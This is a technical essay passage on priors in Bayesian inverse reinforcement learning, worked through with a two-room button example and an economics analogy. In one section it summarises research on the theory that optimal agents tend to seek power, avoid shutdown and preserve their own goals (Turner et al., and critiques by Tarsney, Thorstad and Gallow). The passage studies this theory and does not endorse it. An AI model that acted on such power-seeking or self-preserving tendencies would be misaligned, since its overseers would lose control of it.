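Subjectivists, who follow Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, think a prior describes what a particular person believes, so the search for a neutral prior starts from a mistake. On their view, that person should state the prior in terms of quantities they have beliefs about, then use the Jacobian to convert it to whatever variables the computation uses. Someone who has watched many people use the two buttons, and expects most of them to press green between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, has a belief about p. Converting that belief to log-odds gives a bell-shaped prior, and it doesn't matter that it isn't flat. For the same reason, someone who knows that the cube factory's machines are set by edge length can state their prior in terms of edge length.

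Savage remarked that nobody had precisely defined the expression "know nothing". Jeffreys replied, "but who needs a definition?" Kass and Wasserman take him to mean that a convention would do. A subjectivist does not need a definition either, because an analyst needs no special justification for holding beliefs that depart from equal probabilities.

This answer removes the inconsistency completely if analysts convert their priors correctly, but it is hard to carry out. Bernardo agrees in his review that scientists should in principle state their real beliefs about every unknown, but calls this a "formidable task" in realistic models. Kass and Wasserman found that methods for drawing out such beliefs had affected statistical practice relatively little. Many analysts use a flat prior instead, and Bernardo said in an interview with Irony and Singpurwalla (1997) that they too often do so without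 knowing precisely what it implies.

The designer of a reward-inference program may well have beliefs about both behaviour and rewards, such as that people rarely walk in circles and that most objects in a room don't matter to the person in it. Both beliefs are reasonable, but a prior that expresses one may contradict the other when converted to the other parameterization. The subjectivist then has to revise one or both until they fit, and subjectivism doesn't specify which. The philosopher Michael Huemer would start from whichever quantity explains the others.

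### Jeffreys' rule applied to rewards

A designer without firm beliefs might still try Jeffreys' rule on Boltzmann choices, since the choice probabilities vary smoothly with the values of the options. The rule works for the press probabilities themselves. In the two-room example, if the observer places the person in each room equally often, Jeffreys' prior is the product of the one-button priors for rooms A and B. If the observer lets the person wander, someone who settles in A reveals little about what they would do in B. The Fisher information is then lower for people who settle in one room, so the rule gives them less prior density than it does when the observer places them in both rooms equally often.

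The rule breaks down when the unknowns are values or rewards. Take a single choice between green, worth u, and red, worth v, with β equal to 1. The probability p of pressing green depends only on u − v. After a green press, the slopes of the log-likelihood are 1 − p for u and −(1 − p) for v. After a red press, they are −p and p. Averaging the products of these slopes gives the Fisher information matrix:

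| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| u | p(1 − p) | −p(1 − p) |
| v | −p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) |

The determinant of the Fisher information matrix is p²(1 − p)² − p²(1 − p)², which is zero for every u and v. Jeffreys' density is therefore zero everywhere, and no rescaling can make it add up to 1. This happens because raising u and v by the same amount doesn't change any choice probability. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, state more generally that when different parameter values predict the same data and no rewriting of the model removes the duplication, the matrix has at least one zero eigenvalue, corresponding to a direction in which the data carry no information.

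The two rooms have four rewards but only two independent press probabilities, so there are two such directions everywhere. One raises all four rewards equally, and the other changes them by different amounts. For instance, the person in the original example is rewarded only for staying in A. A second person also gets 1 for staying in A, but gets −0.9 for moving from A to B, 0.1 for staying in B and 1 for moving from B to A. The Bellman equation gives both people the same difference in value between the buttons in each room, so they press every button with the same probabilities. But the first person can expect a total of 10 when starting in A and 9 when starting in B, while the second can expect 10 in either room, so being moved from B to A would help the first person and make no difference to the second.

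The designer could make the rule usable by fixing some rewards in advance, such as by setting the reward for red to zero in both rooms. The two remaining rewards then correspond one to one with the press probabilities. But this convention rules out the second person before any data arrive, and another could rule out the first.

Ignoring the zero eigenvalues and multiplying the others together doesn't solve the problem either. In the single choice between green and red, this gives a prior that depends on u − v and is flat over the average of u and v. A prior that is flat over the average is not flat over its exponential, so the result still depends on the parameterization. Jaynes's method also gives a prior that is flat over the average if the designer requires the prior to stay the same when both values rise equally. The person's choices provide no information about the average, so the posterior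 has an infinite total however long the observer watches. Replacing the flat prior with a very wide bell curve would make the total finite, but the posterior's spread over the average would then be the width the designer picked. Kass and Wasserman warn about a similar case, in which the data provide little information about one parameter and the conclusions are extremely sensitive to the width of a supposedly vague prior.

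Reference priors have the same limitation, because they rely on missing information, meaning what unlimited repetition would reveal, and here repetition would reveal nothing. *Objective Priors in the Empirical Bayes Framework* (Klebanov, Sikorski and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to data from many individuals, but assumes from the start that different parameter values predict different data. LaMont and Wiggins propose a broader principle of indifference that gives equal prior probability to every distinguishable model. In the two-room example, this principle would treat all the reward functions that produce the same pattern of presses as a single model. The designer would still have to decide how to divide that model's probability between the possibility that the person would be better off in room A and the possibility that they are equally well off in both.

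## What does each prior say people want before any behaviour is seen?

No formal rule settles where the prior belongs, so designers usually pick a convenient one, such as independent bell curves. On a small test grid, Bajgar and colleagues gave every reward an independent normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A designer could as easily do the same for every Q-value. Each choice implies an opinion about what people want, even though neither looks like one, and in the two-room example we can work out exactly what that opinion is.

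Green keeps the person in the same room, red moves them to the other one, and γ is 0.9. Depending on which button is better in each room, a person has one of four optimal policies:

- **Stay put:** green in both rooms.
- **Keep moving:** red in both rooms.
- **Settle in A:** green in A, red in B.
- **Settle in B:** red in A, green in B.

These policies describe what someone would do without the slips that the Boltzmann model allows.

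### Independent Q-values

Suppose the designer gives each of the four Q-values an independent standard normal prior. Because the priors are identical, each button in room A has a 50% chance of having the higher Q-value. The same is true in room B, and the two rooms are independent, so each of the four policies has a prior probability of 25%.

Making the four deterministic policies equally likely would give the same figures, as would putting a flat prior on the probability of pressing green in each room. The calculation doesn't depend on the discount factor or on what the buttons do, so each policy would still have a probability of 25% if the red button did nothing.

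### Independent rewards

The designer could instead put the independent standard normal priors on the rewards: a for staying in A, b for staying in B, c for moving from A to B, and d for moving from B to A.

Someone who stays put collects a forever in room A, which is worth a / (1 − 0.9) = 10a, or b forever in room B, which is worth 10b. A policy is optimal if no single change of button improves on it. In room A, the alternative is to press red once, collect c, and then stay in B, so staying put requires 10a > c + 0.9 × 10b. Dividing by 10 and doing the same for room B gives two conditions:

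X = a − 0.9b − 0.1c > 0

Y = b − 0.9a − 0.1d > 0

X and Y are sums of normal variables, so they are jointly normal with a mean of 0. For two such variables with correlation ρ, the bivariate normal orthant formula gives the probability that both are positive:

P(X > 0 and Y > 0) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Each variable has a variance of 1 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 1.82. Their covariance is −0.9 − 0.9 = −1.8, because a and b appear in both with opposite signs. The correlation is −1.8 / 1.82 = −0.989, and the probability that staying put is optimal is 2.4%.

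For someone who keeps moving, the value of being in A is c + 0.9d + 0.81c + …, which adds up to (c + 0.9d) / 0.19. Pressing green once before carrying on must not be an improvement, and the corresponding conditions are

c + 0.9d − 1.9a > 0

d + 0.9c − 1.9b > 0

Here each variance is 1 + 0.81 + 3.61 = 5.42 and the covariance is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the correlation is 0.332 and the probability is 30.4%. The remaining 67.2% divides equally between settling in A and settling in B, at 33.6% each, because swapping the rooms' names changes nothing.

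For a general discount factor, the correlation is −2γ / (1 + γ² + (1 − γ)²) for staying put and 2γ / (1 + γ² + (1 + γ)²) for keeping moving. The probabilities change as follows:

| Discount factor | Stay put | Keep moving | Settle in A | Settle in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 29.6% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 30.4% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.2% | 30.4% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

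At a discount factor (γ) of 0, people care only about the current press, so Q-values and rewards are the same thing and the two priors agree. As people become more patient, the prior over rewards makes it very unlikely that they would stay put in both rooms, because almost any difference in reward between the rooms is enough to make them leave the worse one. Suppose staying in A gives slightly more reward than staying in B. When γ is 0.9, someone in B will move to A unless the reward for moving is lower than the reward for staying in B by more than nine times that difference. When γ is 0.99, it has to be lower by more than 99 times the difference.

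Widening the prior does not help, because multiplying all four rewards by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Staying put would still have a probability of 2.4% here with the standard deviation of 10 that Bajgar and colleagues used.

### What the two priors assume about people

A designer who chooses independent rewards assumes that people have favourite places or activities and will travel to reach them. Under this prior, if green is the better button for someone in A, there is a 93% chance that red is the better button for them in B, because someone who wants to stay in A usually wants to return there. Under independent Q-values, that chance is 50%, because the designer assumes that someone's best choice in one room is unrelated to their best choice in the other, even though one button in each room leads to the other.

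Independent Q-values also give all four rewards a negative mean, although every Q-value has a mean of 0. By the Bellman equation, each reward is a Q-value minus 0.9 times the larger Q-value in the room where the person ends up. The larger of two independent standard normal variables has a mean of 1/√π, or 0.564, and a variance of 1 − 1/π, or 0.682. Each reward therefore has a mean of −0.9 × 0.564, or about −0.51.

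The spread depends on whether the button moves the person. If it does, the two terms come from different rooms and are independent, so the variance is 1 + 0.81 × 0.682 = 1.55 and the standard deviation is about 1.25. If the person stays in place, the Q-value we subtract from is also one of the two candidates for the maximum. Its covariance with the maximum is 1/2, which lowers the variance by 2 × 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.9, to 0.65, and the standard deviation to about 0.81.

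The rewards are not normally distributed either, because each depends on a maximum over Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) also start from normally distributed Q-values, and they replace this maximum with a normal approximation that Clark published in 1961. The distortion is easy to see when a press keeps the person in place, as green does in A. If green is the better button there, its reward is its Q-value minus 0.9 times the same Q-value, or a tenth of it. For the half of the prior where this is true, the reward for staying has a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of only 0.08.

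Under this prior, the average reward is 0.06 for the better button in each room and −1.07 for the worse one. The designer has in effect assumed that people mostly avoid unpleasant things and get little from what they choose. The rewards for moving from A to B and from B to A are also negatively correlated (−0.58), so people who enjoy the trip one way tend to dislike the trip back. Someone who enjoyed both trips could go back and forth forever and collect a large total reward, which the prior makes unlikely.

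If rewards are independent standard normals, large totals are common. Someone starting in A can get 10a by staying, c + 9b by moving to B and staying there, or (c + 0.9d) / 0.19 by going back and forth. The best of these is worth 7.3 on average. If Q-values are independent standard normals instead, being in either room is worth 0.56 on average, although the individual rewards have a similar spread under both priors.

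The designer could centre the Q-values on 5.1 instead of 0, which would bring the average reward back to 0. But the rewards would keep their unequal spreads and their correlations, and each policy would still have a probability of 25%. To reproduce the prior on independent rewards, the designer would need Q-values that depend on one another, because the value of pressing red in A includes the value of being in B.

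### The factor that links the two densities

The general conversion between the two priors is the change-of-variables rule with a particular Jacobian. In their 2024 paper, Bajgar and colleagues write it as

p_Q(Q) = p_R((I − γP)Q) × det(I − γP)

Here p_Q and p_R are the prior densities over Q-values and rewards, Q is the list of Q-values, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix P has a row and a column for each combination of room and button. Each row gives the probabilities of the next press if the person follows the optimal policy from then on. Solving the Bellman equation for the rewards gives (I − γP)Q.

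The matrix P changes only when the optimal policy changes. In the two rooms, the determinant therefore has one value for each policy:

- **Stay put:** 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The reward for green is a tenth of its Q-value in both rooms, so the conversion shrinks two of the four dimensions by a factor of ten.
- **Keep moving:** 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The reward for red in each room is its Q-value minus 0.9 times the Q-value of red in the other room.
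- **Settle in A or settle in B:** 0.1. Only the button that keeps the person in their favourite room has a reward equal to a tenth of its Q-value.

The rewards for the remaining buttons are their own Q-values minus multiples of other Q-values, which slides the region sideways without changing its volume.

If two small blocks of Q-values are the same size, and keeping moving is optimal in one while staying put is optimal in the other, the first corresponds to a block of rewards 19 times as large (0.19 / 0.01). A prior that is flat on rewards therefore gives the first block 19 times as much weight. With independent normal rewards, the two policies' total probabilities differ by a factor of only about 13, because the normal density also varies with the rewards.

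A program that works with Q-values but takes its prior on rewards needs the determinant. Leaving it out divides each policy's probability by its determinant, before rescaling:

| Optimal policy | Determinant | Independent Q-values | Independent rewards | Independent rewards, determinant left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0.01 | 25% | 2.4% | 22.1% |
| Keep moving | 0.19 | 25% | 30.4% | 15.0% |
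| Settle in A | 0.1 | 25% | 33.6% | 31.5% |
| Settle in B | 0.1 | 25% | 33.6% | 31.5% |

Omitting the determinant makes staying put about nine times as probable before any data arrive, but Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting it made no significant difference to their samples.

The effect can be much larger in bigger environments. When the dynamics are deterministic, the determinant is a product with one factor of 1 − γⁿ for each loop of n presses that the person can end up in under the policy. In a house with ten rooms, staying put gives ten loops of one press each, so the determinant is 0.1¹⁰. Heading for one favourite room and staying there gives a single loop, so the determinant is 0.1. Equal blocks of Q-values for these two policies therefore correspond to blocks of rewards that differ in size by a factor of a billion.

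### Why independent rewards favour keeping options open

Independent rewards also give red a 64% chance of being the better button in each room. In the long run, a patient person who starts in A can stay in A, stay in B, or go back and forth. Two of these three options begin with pressing red, so a prior that treats all the rewards alike tends to favour red. Independent Q-values give red 50% because the designer puts one bell curve on each button, regardless of what the button leads to.

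Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied whether artificial agents would tend to seek power, but their theorems cover anything that maximizes reward in a finite Markov decision process. The theorems therefore also describe what a designer assumes about people by putting a symmetric prior on their rewards.

In their main example, an agent stands at a junction with three exits. One shuts it down permanently, and the other two lead to small rooms where it can still move around. Turner and colleagues measure how much control a state gives the agent by the average value of acting optimally from there:

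POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

V(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over the distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to one other state and remain there, the starting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

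The theorems compare sets of options. Suppose that, after relabelling some states, the agent can do everything after going right that it can do after going left. If the agent can reach the two regions only by making this choice, then going right is optimal for at least as many versions of any reward function as going left. For agents that care only about their long-run average reward, the theorems give the advantage to choices that leave more places to end up. This applies to the two rooms if we treat each press as a state, because leaving A gives access to two long-run patterns and staying gives access to one.

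An action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Power is an average over reward functions, so a few very good outcomes can raise it, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best.

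### Does the result depend on the distribution?

"Most reward functions" has no meaning until someone chooses a distribution over reward functions, an objection Turner and colleagues raise themselves. If all the probability is on a reward function that rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power.

Two priors can treat the four presses in the two rooms identically and still give different probabilities that each policy is optimal. If a designer thinks that people like exactly one press, with a reward of 1, and that each press is equally likely to be the one they like, then keeping moving has a 50% probability of being optimal, each way of settling has 25%, and staying put has zero. If the designer instead thinks that people dislike exactly one press, with a reward of −1, and that each is equally likely, two policies tie for best in every case. Splitting the ties evenly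 gives each of the four policies 25%, the same as under independent Q-values.

Turner and colleagues reply with a symmetry argument that works for any distribution over reward functions. They consider every version of the distribution that can be made by reassigning the rewards among the states. If a version favours the action with fewer options, swapping the rewards of matching states turns it into one that favours the action with more. This swap never turns two different versions into the same one, so at least as many versions favour the action with more options as favour the action with fewer.

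Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the argument with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die immediately to a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible assignments, and dying is best in two of them. In each of those two, swapping the value of dying with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best, so surviving is best in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli also show that the agent need not be optimal, as long as reassigning the values redirects its choices, which is true of many imperfect decision procedures.

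If the rewards are independent and have the same distribution, reassigning them leaves the prior unchanged, so there is only one version to count. The result then means that the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal. This applies to the designer's independent bell curves and explains why red cannot fall below 50% for a sufficiently patient person in the two rooms.

For other distributions, the argument gives every reassignment equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others, and that designers of artificial agents usually try to specify a good reward function. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explicitly treats equal weighting as a way to represent ignorance about an agent's goals. On this view, every assignment of utilities to outcomes should be as probable as any rearrangement of it, and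 none should be ruled out in advance. Tarsney concludes that the claim that most goals favour power has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because without information about an agent's goals, its options often cannot be ranked by power.

This is the principle of indifference applied to outcomes, so it also depends on how one lists them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' example with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move among harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad points out that a sophisticated agent would probably value all these states about equally, so dividing shutdown into many states should not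 affect its decision.

Independent Q-values avoid the Dreamland problem because they give each exit the same chance however many states lie behind it. But they are sensitive to the number of buttons. If the electrician installs a second red button in room A that does the same thing as the first, and the designer gives it an independent Q-value, the probability that moving is best rises from 50% to 67%. The designer could instead put independent values on whole sequences of presses. In the original rooms, half of all ten-press sequences begin with green and half with red, so this prior favours neither button for the first press.

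Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that randomly selected desires bias a rational agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its own desires. A program whose prior treats goals as random would therefore predict these tendencies in the person it observes, even though its designer never intended to assume them.

Thorstad's other objection is that rearranging goals doesn't show which goals someone is likely to have. Thorstad imagines four options, which are to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values them at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In three-quarters of the possible rearrangements of these numbers, one of the crimes has the highest value. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share, but it would not make an ordinary person more likely to commit one. Independent bell curves with the same mean and width give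 all these rearrangements equal prior probability, whether the designer puts them on the rewards or on the Q-values.

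## Does watching more behaviour make the choice stop mattering?

More data usually make the choice of prior less important. After 400 presses of a single pair of buttons, two observers with different flat priors agreed on the probability of a green press to within about a tenth of a percentage point. In the two rooms, observers will also come to agree on how often the person presses each button. But they may never agree on the rewards, because many reward functions predict exactly the same presses, and more watching cannot distinguish between them.

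This is harmless if a program only has to act well in the environment where it watched the person, because any reward function that fits the behaviour will then do, as Skalse and colleagues point out. It matters when the environment changes, or when the program has to judge whether the person would be better off somewhere else.

### Which rewards produce the same behaviour

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. Researchers now call it potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward R with

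R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each move now adds the discounted potential of the state the person enters to the reward and subtracts the potential of the state they leave. Leaving a state on the next move cancels what entering it added. Over an infinite sequence of moves, all the potential terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state, which the person's actions can't affect.

Potential shaping explains why the two people in the earlier example press every button equally often, although only one of them is better off in A than in B. Giving room B a potential of −1 and room A a potential of 0 turns the rewards of the person who only likes staying in A into the other person's rewards.

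Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping is the only source of ambiguity for a Boltzmann person when rewards depend only on the state and the action. If rewards can also depend on the destination, the observer also can't tell how an action's average reward divides among its possible destinations. Someone who always acted optimally would reveal much less, because the observer would learn which button is better in each room but not by how much. With a Boltzmann person, the observer can infer how much worse a button is from how often the person presses it.

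Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the reward functions that fit a policy. They use the economists' version of the Boltzmann model, which has a smoothed maximum in the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, λ is 1/β, and v(s) is the value of being in state s. The observer can estimate π as precisely as they like by watching longer, but v can be any function of the state. For each choice of v, exactly one reward function produces both the observed behaviour and those values.

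We get the same answer by counting the unknowns, as we did with the two rooms earlier. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards but only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. For a grid of 144 squares, that means 144 undetermined numbers. Adding buttons doesn't help, because each new button in a room adds one reward and one independent probability.

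### The part of a prior that data cannot revise

Any prior on rewards splits into a prior on policies and a prior on rewards given the policy:

p(R) = p(π) × p(R | π)

The likelihood depends on the reward function only through the policy, so observing data D changes only the first factor:

p(R | D) = p(π | D) × p(R | π)

As data accumulate, p(π | D) narrows to a single policy, but the other factor, p(R | π), stays the same however many presses are observed. A prior on Q-values or on rewards sets both factors, whereas a prior on policies sets only p(π | D), the factor that data can revise.

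In 1974, the economist Jacques Drèze suggested dividing a prior like this for systems of equations such as supply and demand. Baumeister and Hamilton (2014) discuss his suggestion in *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information*. They explain more generally that when data cannot distinguish among a set of hypotheses, prior beliefs can affect the conclusions even with an infinite sample. They note that statisticians who study such models already understood this well, citing Poirier (1998) and Moon and Schorfheide (2012).

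Beliefs about rewards can still change as data arrive, because the data reveal the policy and the prior over rewards can depend on the policy. An observer might think that people who keep returning to a room are usually happier there, and so become more confident that this person is happier in A. But this link comes from the prior, and observing more presses cannot test it.

### The two rooms with unlimited data

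Suppose an observer has watched someone for so long that the frequencies are exact. The person presses green 73% of the time in A and red 73% of the time in B. With β equal to 1, green is worth 1 more than red in A, and red is worth 1 more than green in B. The discount factor is 0.9, as before.

One program starts with an independent standard normal prior on each Q-value. If two such values are known to differ by 1, their means are 0.5 and −0.5, because their difference is independent of their sum. The better button in each room therefore has a mean Q-value of 0.5 and the worse one −0.5. The Bellman equation then gives the mean rewards, such as 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05 for green in A.

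Another program puts the independent standard normal priors on the rewards. Let V_A and V_B be the values of the better button in each room. The data then tie the four rewards to these two unknowns:

- staying in A: a = 0.1 V_A
- staying in B: b = 0.1 V_B − 1
- moving from A to B: c = V_A − 1 − 0.9 V_B
- moving from B to A: d = V_B − 0.9 V_A

The posterior density is proportional to exp(−(a² + b² + c² + d²) / 2). The Jacobian between Q-values and rewards makes no difference, because it is the same for every reward function under which settling in A is optimal. Since the posterior is normal, its mean is the point where the sum of squares is smallest. Setting the derivatives to zero gives 1.82 V_A − 1.8 V_B = 1 and 1.82 V_B − 1.8 V_A = −0.8, so V_A is 5.25 and V_B is 4.75.

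| Posterior mean | Prior on Q-values | Prior on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for green in A (stay) | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Reward for red in A (go to B) | −0.95 | −0.028 |
| Reward for green in B (stay) | −0.95 | −0.525 |
| Reward for red in B (go to A) | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| Value of being in A | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| Value of being in B | 0.5 | 4.75 |

With the prior on Q-values, the program infers that the person wants to take the actions they take. They mildly enjoy pressing green in A and red in B, dislike the other two presses, and are equally well off in either room. If the prior is on rewards instead, the program infers that the person wants to be in A. Staying there is pleasant, staying in B is unpleasant, and moving between the rooms hardly matters. Both reward functions fit the presses perfectly. They differ because the first program finds the solution with the smallest Q-values and the second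 finds the one with the smallest rewards.

An observer who assumed that the person never thinks ahead would get the same estimate as the prior on Q-values gives. If both rooms have the same value, the future cancels out of every choice, so differences in Q-value are just differences in immediate reward. Cao and colleagues argue that the many IRL methods based on maximum entropy tacitly treat the person as short-sighted in this way.

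The posterior probabilities differ too. Before any data, both programs give a 50% chance that the person is better off in A than in B. After unlimited data, the program with the prior on Q-values still gives 50%, while the one with the prior on rewards gives 75%.

### Rewiring room B

Now suppose an electrician swaps the effects of the two buttons in B, so that red keeps the person there and green takes them to A. The person is in B, and each program has to decide what to do on their behalf. It compares pressing red forever with pressing green once and then staying in A.

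| Expected value of each plan | Prior on Q-values | Prior on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in B | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Go to A and stay there | −0.5 | 4.20 |

The program with the prior on Q-values leaves the person in B, where they can keep pressing the red button they seem to like. The program with the prior on rewards takes them to A. Both programs already have complete information about the person's original behaviour, so watching more of it could not make their choices match.

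Neither program's decision warrants much confidence. Staying in B is the better plan with a probability of only 54% under the posterior from the prior on Q-values, and going to A is better with a probability of 70% under the posterior from the prior on rewards. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) give this kind of lasting ambiguity as a reason to infer a full posterior instead of a single reward function. A full posterior does show the doubt here, but how much it shows also depends on the prior. If both designers used a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the mean rewards and the decisions would stay the same, but the probabilities would fall to about 50% and 52%.

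The example also assumes that rewards depend on the buttons. If they depended on the trips instead, swapping the buttons would only change the labels, and both programs would take the person to A. An observer unsure which is right has to consider rewards that depend on the room, the button and the destination together. The original behaviour then provides no evidence about pressing red in B and staying there, since that never happened. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every action whose effects change, a reward function can fit all the earlier behaviour and still give that action any average reward in the new environment.

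### The same dispute in economics

Macroeconomists face this problem when they try to separate the causes of economic fluctuations. They often use a vector autoregression, which predicts several variables, such as wages and employment, from the recent values of all of them. The prediction errors are usually correlated, and economists want to trace them to separate shocks, such as a change in the demand for labour and a change in its supply. The data determine how large the errors are and how they move together, but many combinations of shocks would produce the same pattern. These combinations differ by a rotation or reflection, which plays the same role as the free values of the rooms.

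In hundreds of studies, economists have narrowed the possibilities with sign restrictions, such as keeping only the rotations in which a rise in labour demand raises both wages and employment. Several rotations usually survive, and the standard method gives all of them equal prior probability. Baumeister and Hamilton showed that the prior this implies for the size of a shock's effects depends on the number of variables. With two variables, the largest possible effects are more probable than effects near zero. With three, all sizes are equally probable, and with four or more, effects near zero are the most probable.

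With two variables, a shock's effect is proportional to the cosine of an angle, and the prior is flat over that angle. Effects larger than 90% of the maximum, in either direction, therefore get 29% of the prior probability, and effects smaller than 10% of the maximum get 6%.

Baumeister and Hamilton applied the standard method to American wages and employment from 1970 to 2014. They wanted to estimate the elasticity of labour demand, which is the percentage change in employment when a supply shock raises wages by 1%. Economists assume it is negative, and the data did not rule out any negative value. The estimates, built up from many random draws, reproduced the implied prior, cut off at zero. Baumeister and Hamilton write that researchers who use this method can think they are analysing data when they are doing "nothing more than generating draws from a prior distribution". They recommend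 stating priors openly in terms of elasticities, about which economists have evidence from other studies. For example, an elasticity of −100 fits these data as well as any other negative value, but no coherent economic model would allow it.

The method's defenders have made two main replies. Inoue and Kilian, in *The Role of the Prior in Estimating VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*, object that critics examined the prior on effects with the size and correlation of the errors fixed at their estimated values. A researcher who doesn't yet know those values has a different prior, averaged over all the values they might take. In *The Conventional Impulse Response Prior in VAR Models with Sign Restrictions* (2025), they simulate this averaged prior for several published models of monetary policy and of gasoline and oil prices, and find nothing obviously unreasonable in it.

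Inoue and Kilian are right that a researcher should look at the averaged version of the prior to see what it assumed before any data. But as data accumulate, the researcher learns the size and correlation of the errors, and the part of the prior that still affects the conclusions is the part the critics examined. Inoue and Kilian accept that different priors can lead to different conclusions, and they advise caution if the data leave a wide range of possibilities and the researcher doesn't believe the implied prior. In the two-room example, the data don't constrain V_A or V_B at all, and a designer who chose independent Q-values for convenience may not believe what they imply about rewards.

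The other reply considers all the effects together instead of one at a time. In *Uniform Priors for Impulse Responses*, Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2025) prove that a uniform prior over rotations is necessary and sufficient for a uniform joint prior over all the sets of effects that the data allow. This is compatible with Baumeister and Hamilton's result, because a uniform joint prior need not be uniform over each effect. Similarly, if someone picks a point uniformly from the edge of a circle, its horizontal position is more likely to be near the far left or far right than near the middle.

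In an earlier draft, Arias and colleagues (2023) added that uneven priors on single effects typically don't drive the conclusions, as long as the researcher doesn't fix the size and correlation of the errors in advance. This is reassuring for many applications, but the priors could still drive the conclusions when the data leave a wide range of answers possible. The mathematics is largely undisputed. A researcher has reason to use the standard method if they want to be neutral about the whole pattern of effects, but not if they want to be neutral about a single elasticity. Giacomini and Kitagawa avoid choosing between the two by testing how far the conclusions change under different priors on the rotations.

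### Watching the person somewhere else

Observers can remove the ambiguity by watching the same person under different dynamics. After the electrician rewires room B, someone with the mean rewards from the prior on Q-values would press red there 73% of the time. Someone with the mean rewards from the prior on rewards would press green 60% of the time. A few dozen presses would usually be enough to tell them apart.

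Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments with different dynamics or discount factors can determine the rewards, up to a constant added to all of them. This requires that no change in the values of the states, other than adding a constant, can change the rewards in the same way in both environments. Swapping the buttons in B meets this requirement if the rewards belong to the buttons. Observing someone in the original rooms who has the same rewards but a different, known discount factor would also meet it.

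The two environments must also differ enough. Observers can only estimate how often people press each button, and if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in these estimates can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. The person must also have the same rewards in both environments and understand how the new one works. Someone who hasn't noticed the rewiring will keep pressing red in B out of habit, and an observer could mistake this for a preference for red buttons.

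In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the experimenter choose the environments, for example by rearranging a maze. They consider people who always act optimally, so the scale of the rewards is ambiguous too. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, an experimenter who uses a suitable series of environments can identify rewards that depend only on the state, except for their scale and a constant.

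### Watching someone who is running out of time

A deadline can sometimes replace a second environment. Suppose the person starts in A and knows they have exactly two presses. Nothing follows the last press, so how often they choose each button reveals the difference in immediate reward between the buttons in the room they have reached. The first press also depends on how much a last press is worth in each room. By combining the two, the observer can work out all four rewards up to a constant. If the person instead keeps pressing forever in the same rooms, two numbers remain unknown because their time horizon never changes.

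In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study environments with deterministic dynamics in which the person can eventually get from any press to any other. They prove that a long enough deadline identifies the rewards up to a constant if and only if the environment doesn't force the person through its states in a fixed rhythm. One state where the person can stay put is enough to break the rhythm. They therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice like from their behaviour in a maze should let them stay still.

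If both buttons in each room moved the person to the other room, the person would alternate between rooms whichever button they pressed. An observer could then add 0.9 to every reward in A and subtract 1 from every reward in B without affecting any choice, because the person could never change how often they visited each room. Kim and colleagues also describe an environment where the person moves at random, regardless of their actions. There, a person who loves one place and is indifferent to all the others could behave exactly like someone who likes every place equally.

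The method is less useful for everyday behaviour because the observer has to watch many short episodes, know how many actions remain in each, and assume that the person knows this too and plans accordingly. A shopper with ten minutes until closing time might meet these conditions, but most of what people do has no such clear end.

### Asking for comparisons

Another way is to ask people which of two short sequences they prefer. In the two rooms, the observer could ask whether the person would rather press green once in A or red once in B. Nothing follows either sequence, so the answer depends only on the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that if people answer with Boltzmann noise, unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible move exactly, including the constant. To get the constant, the observer has to include comparisons with a sequence in which nothing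 happens.

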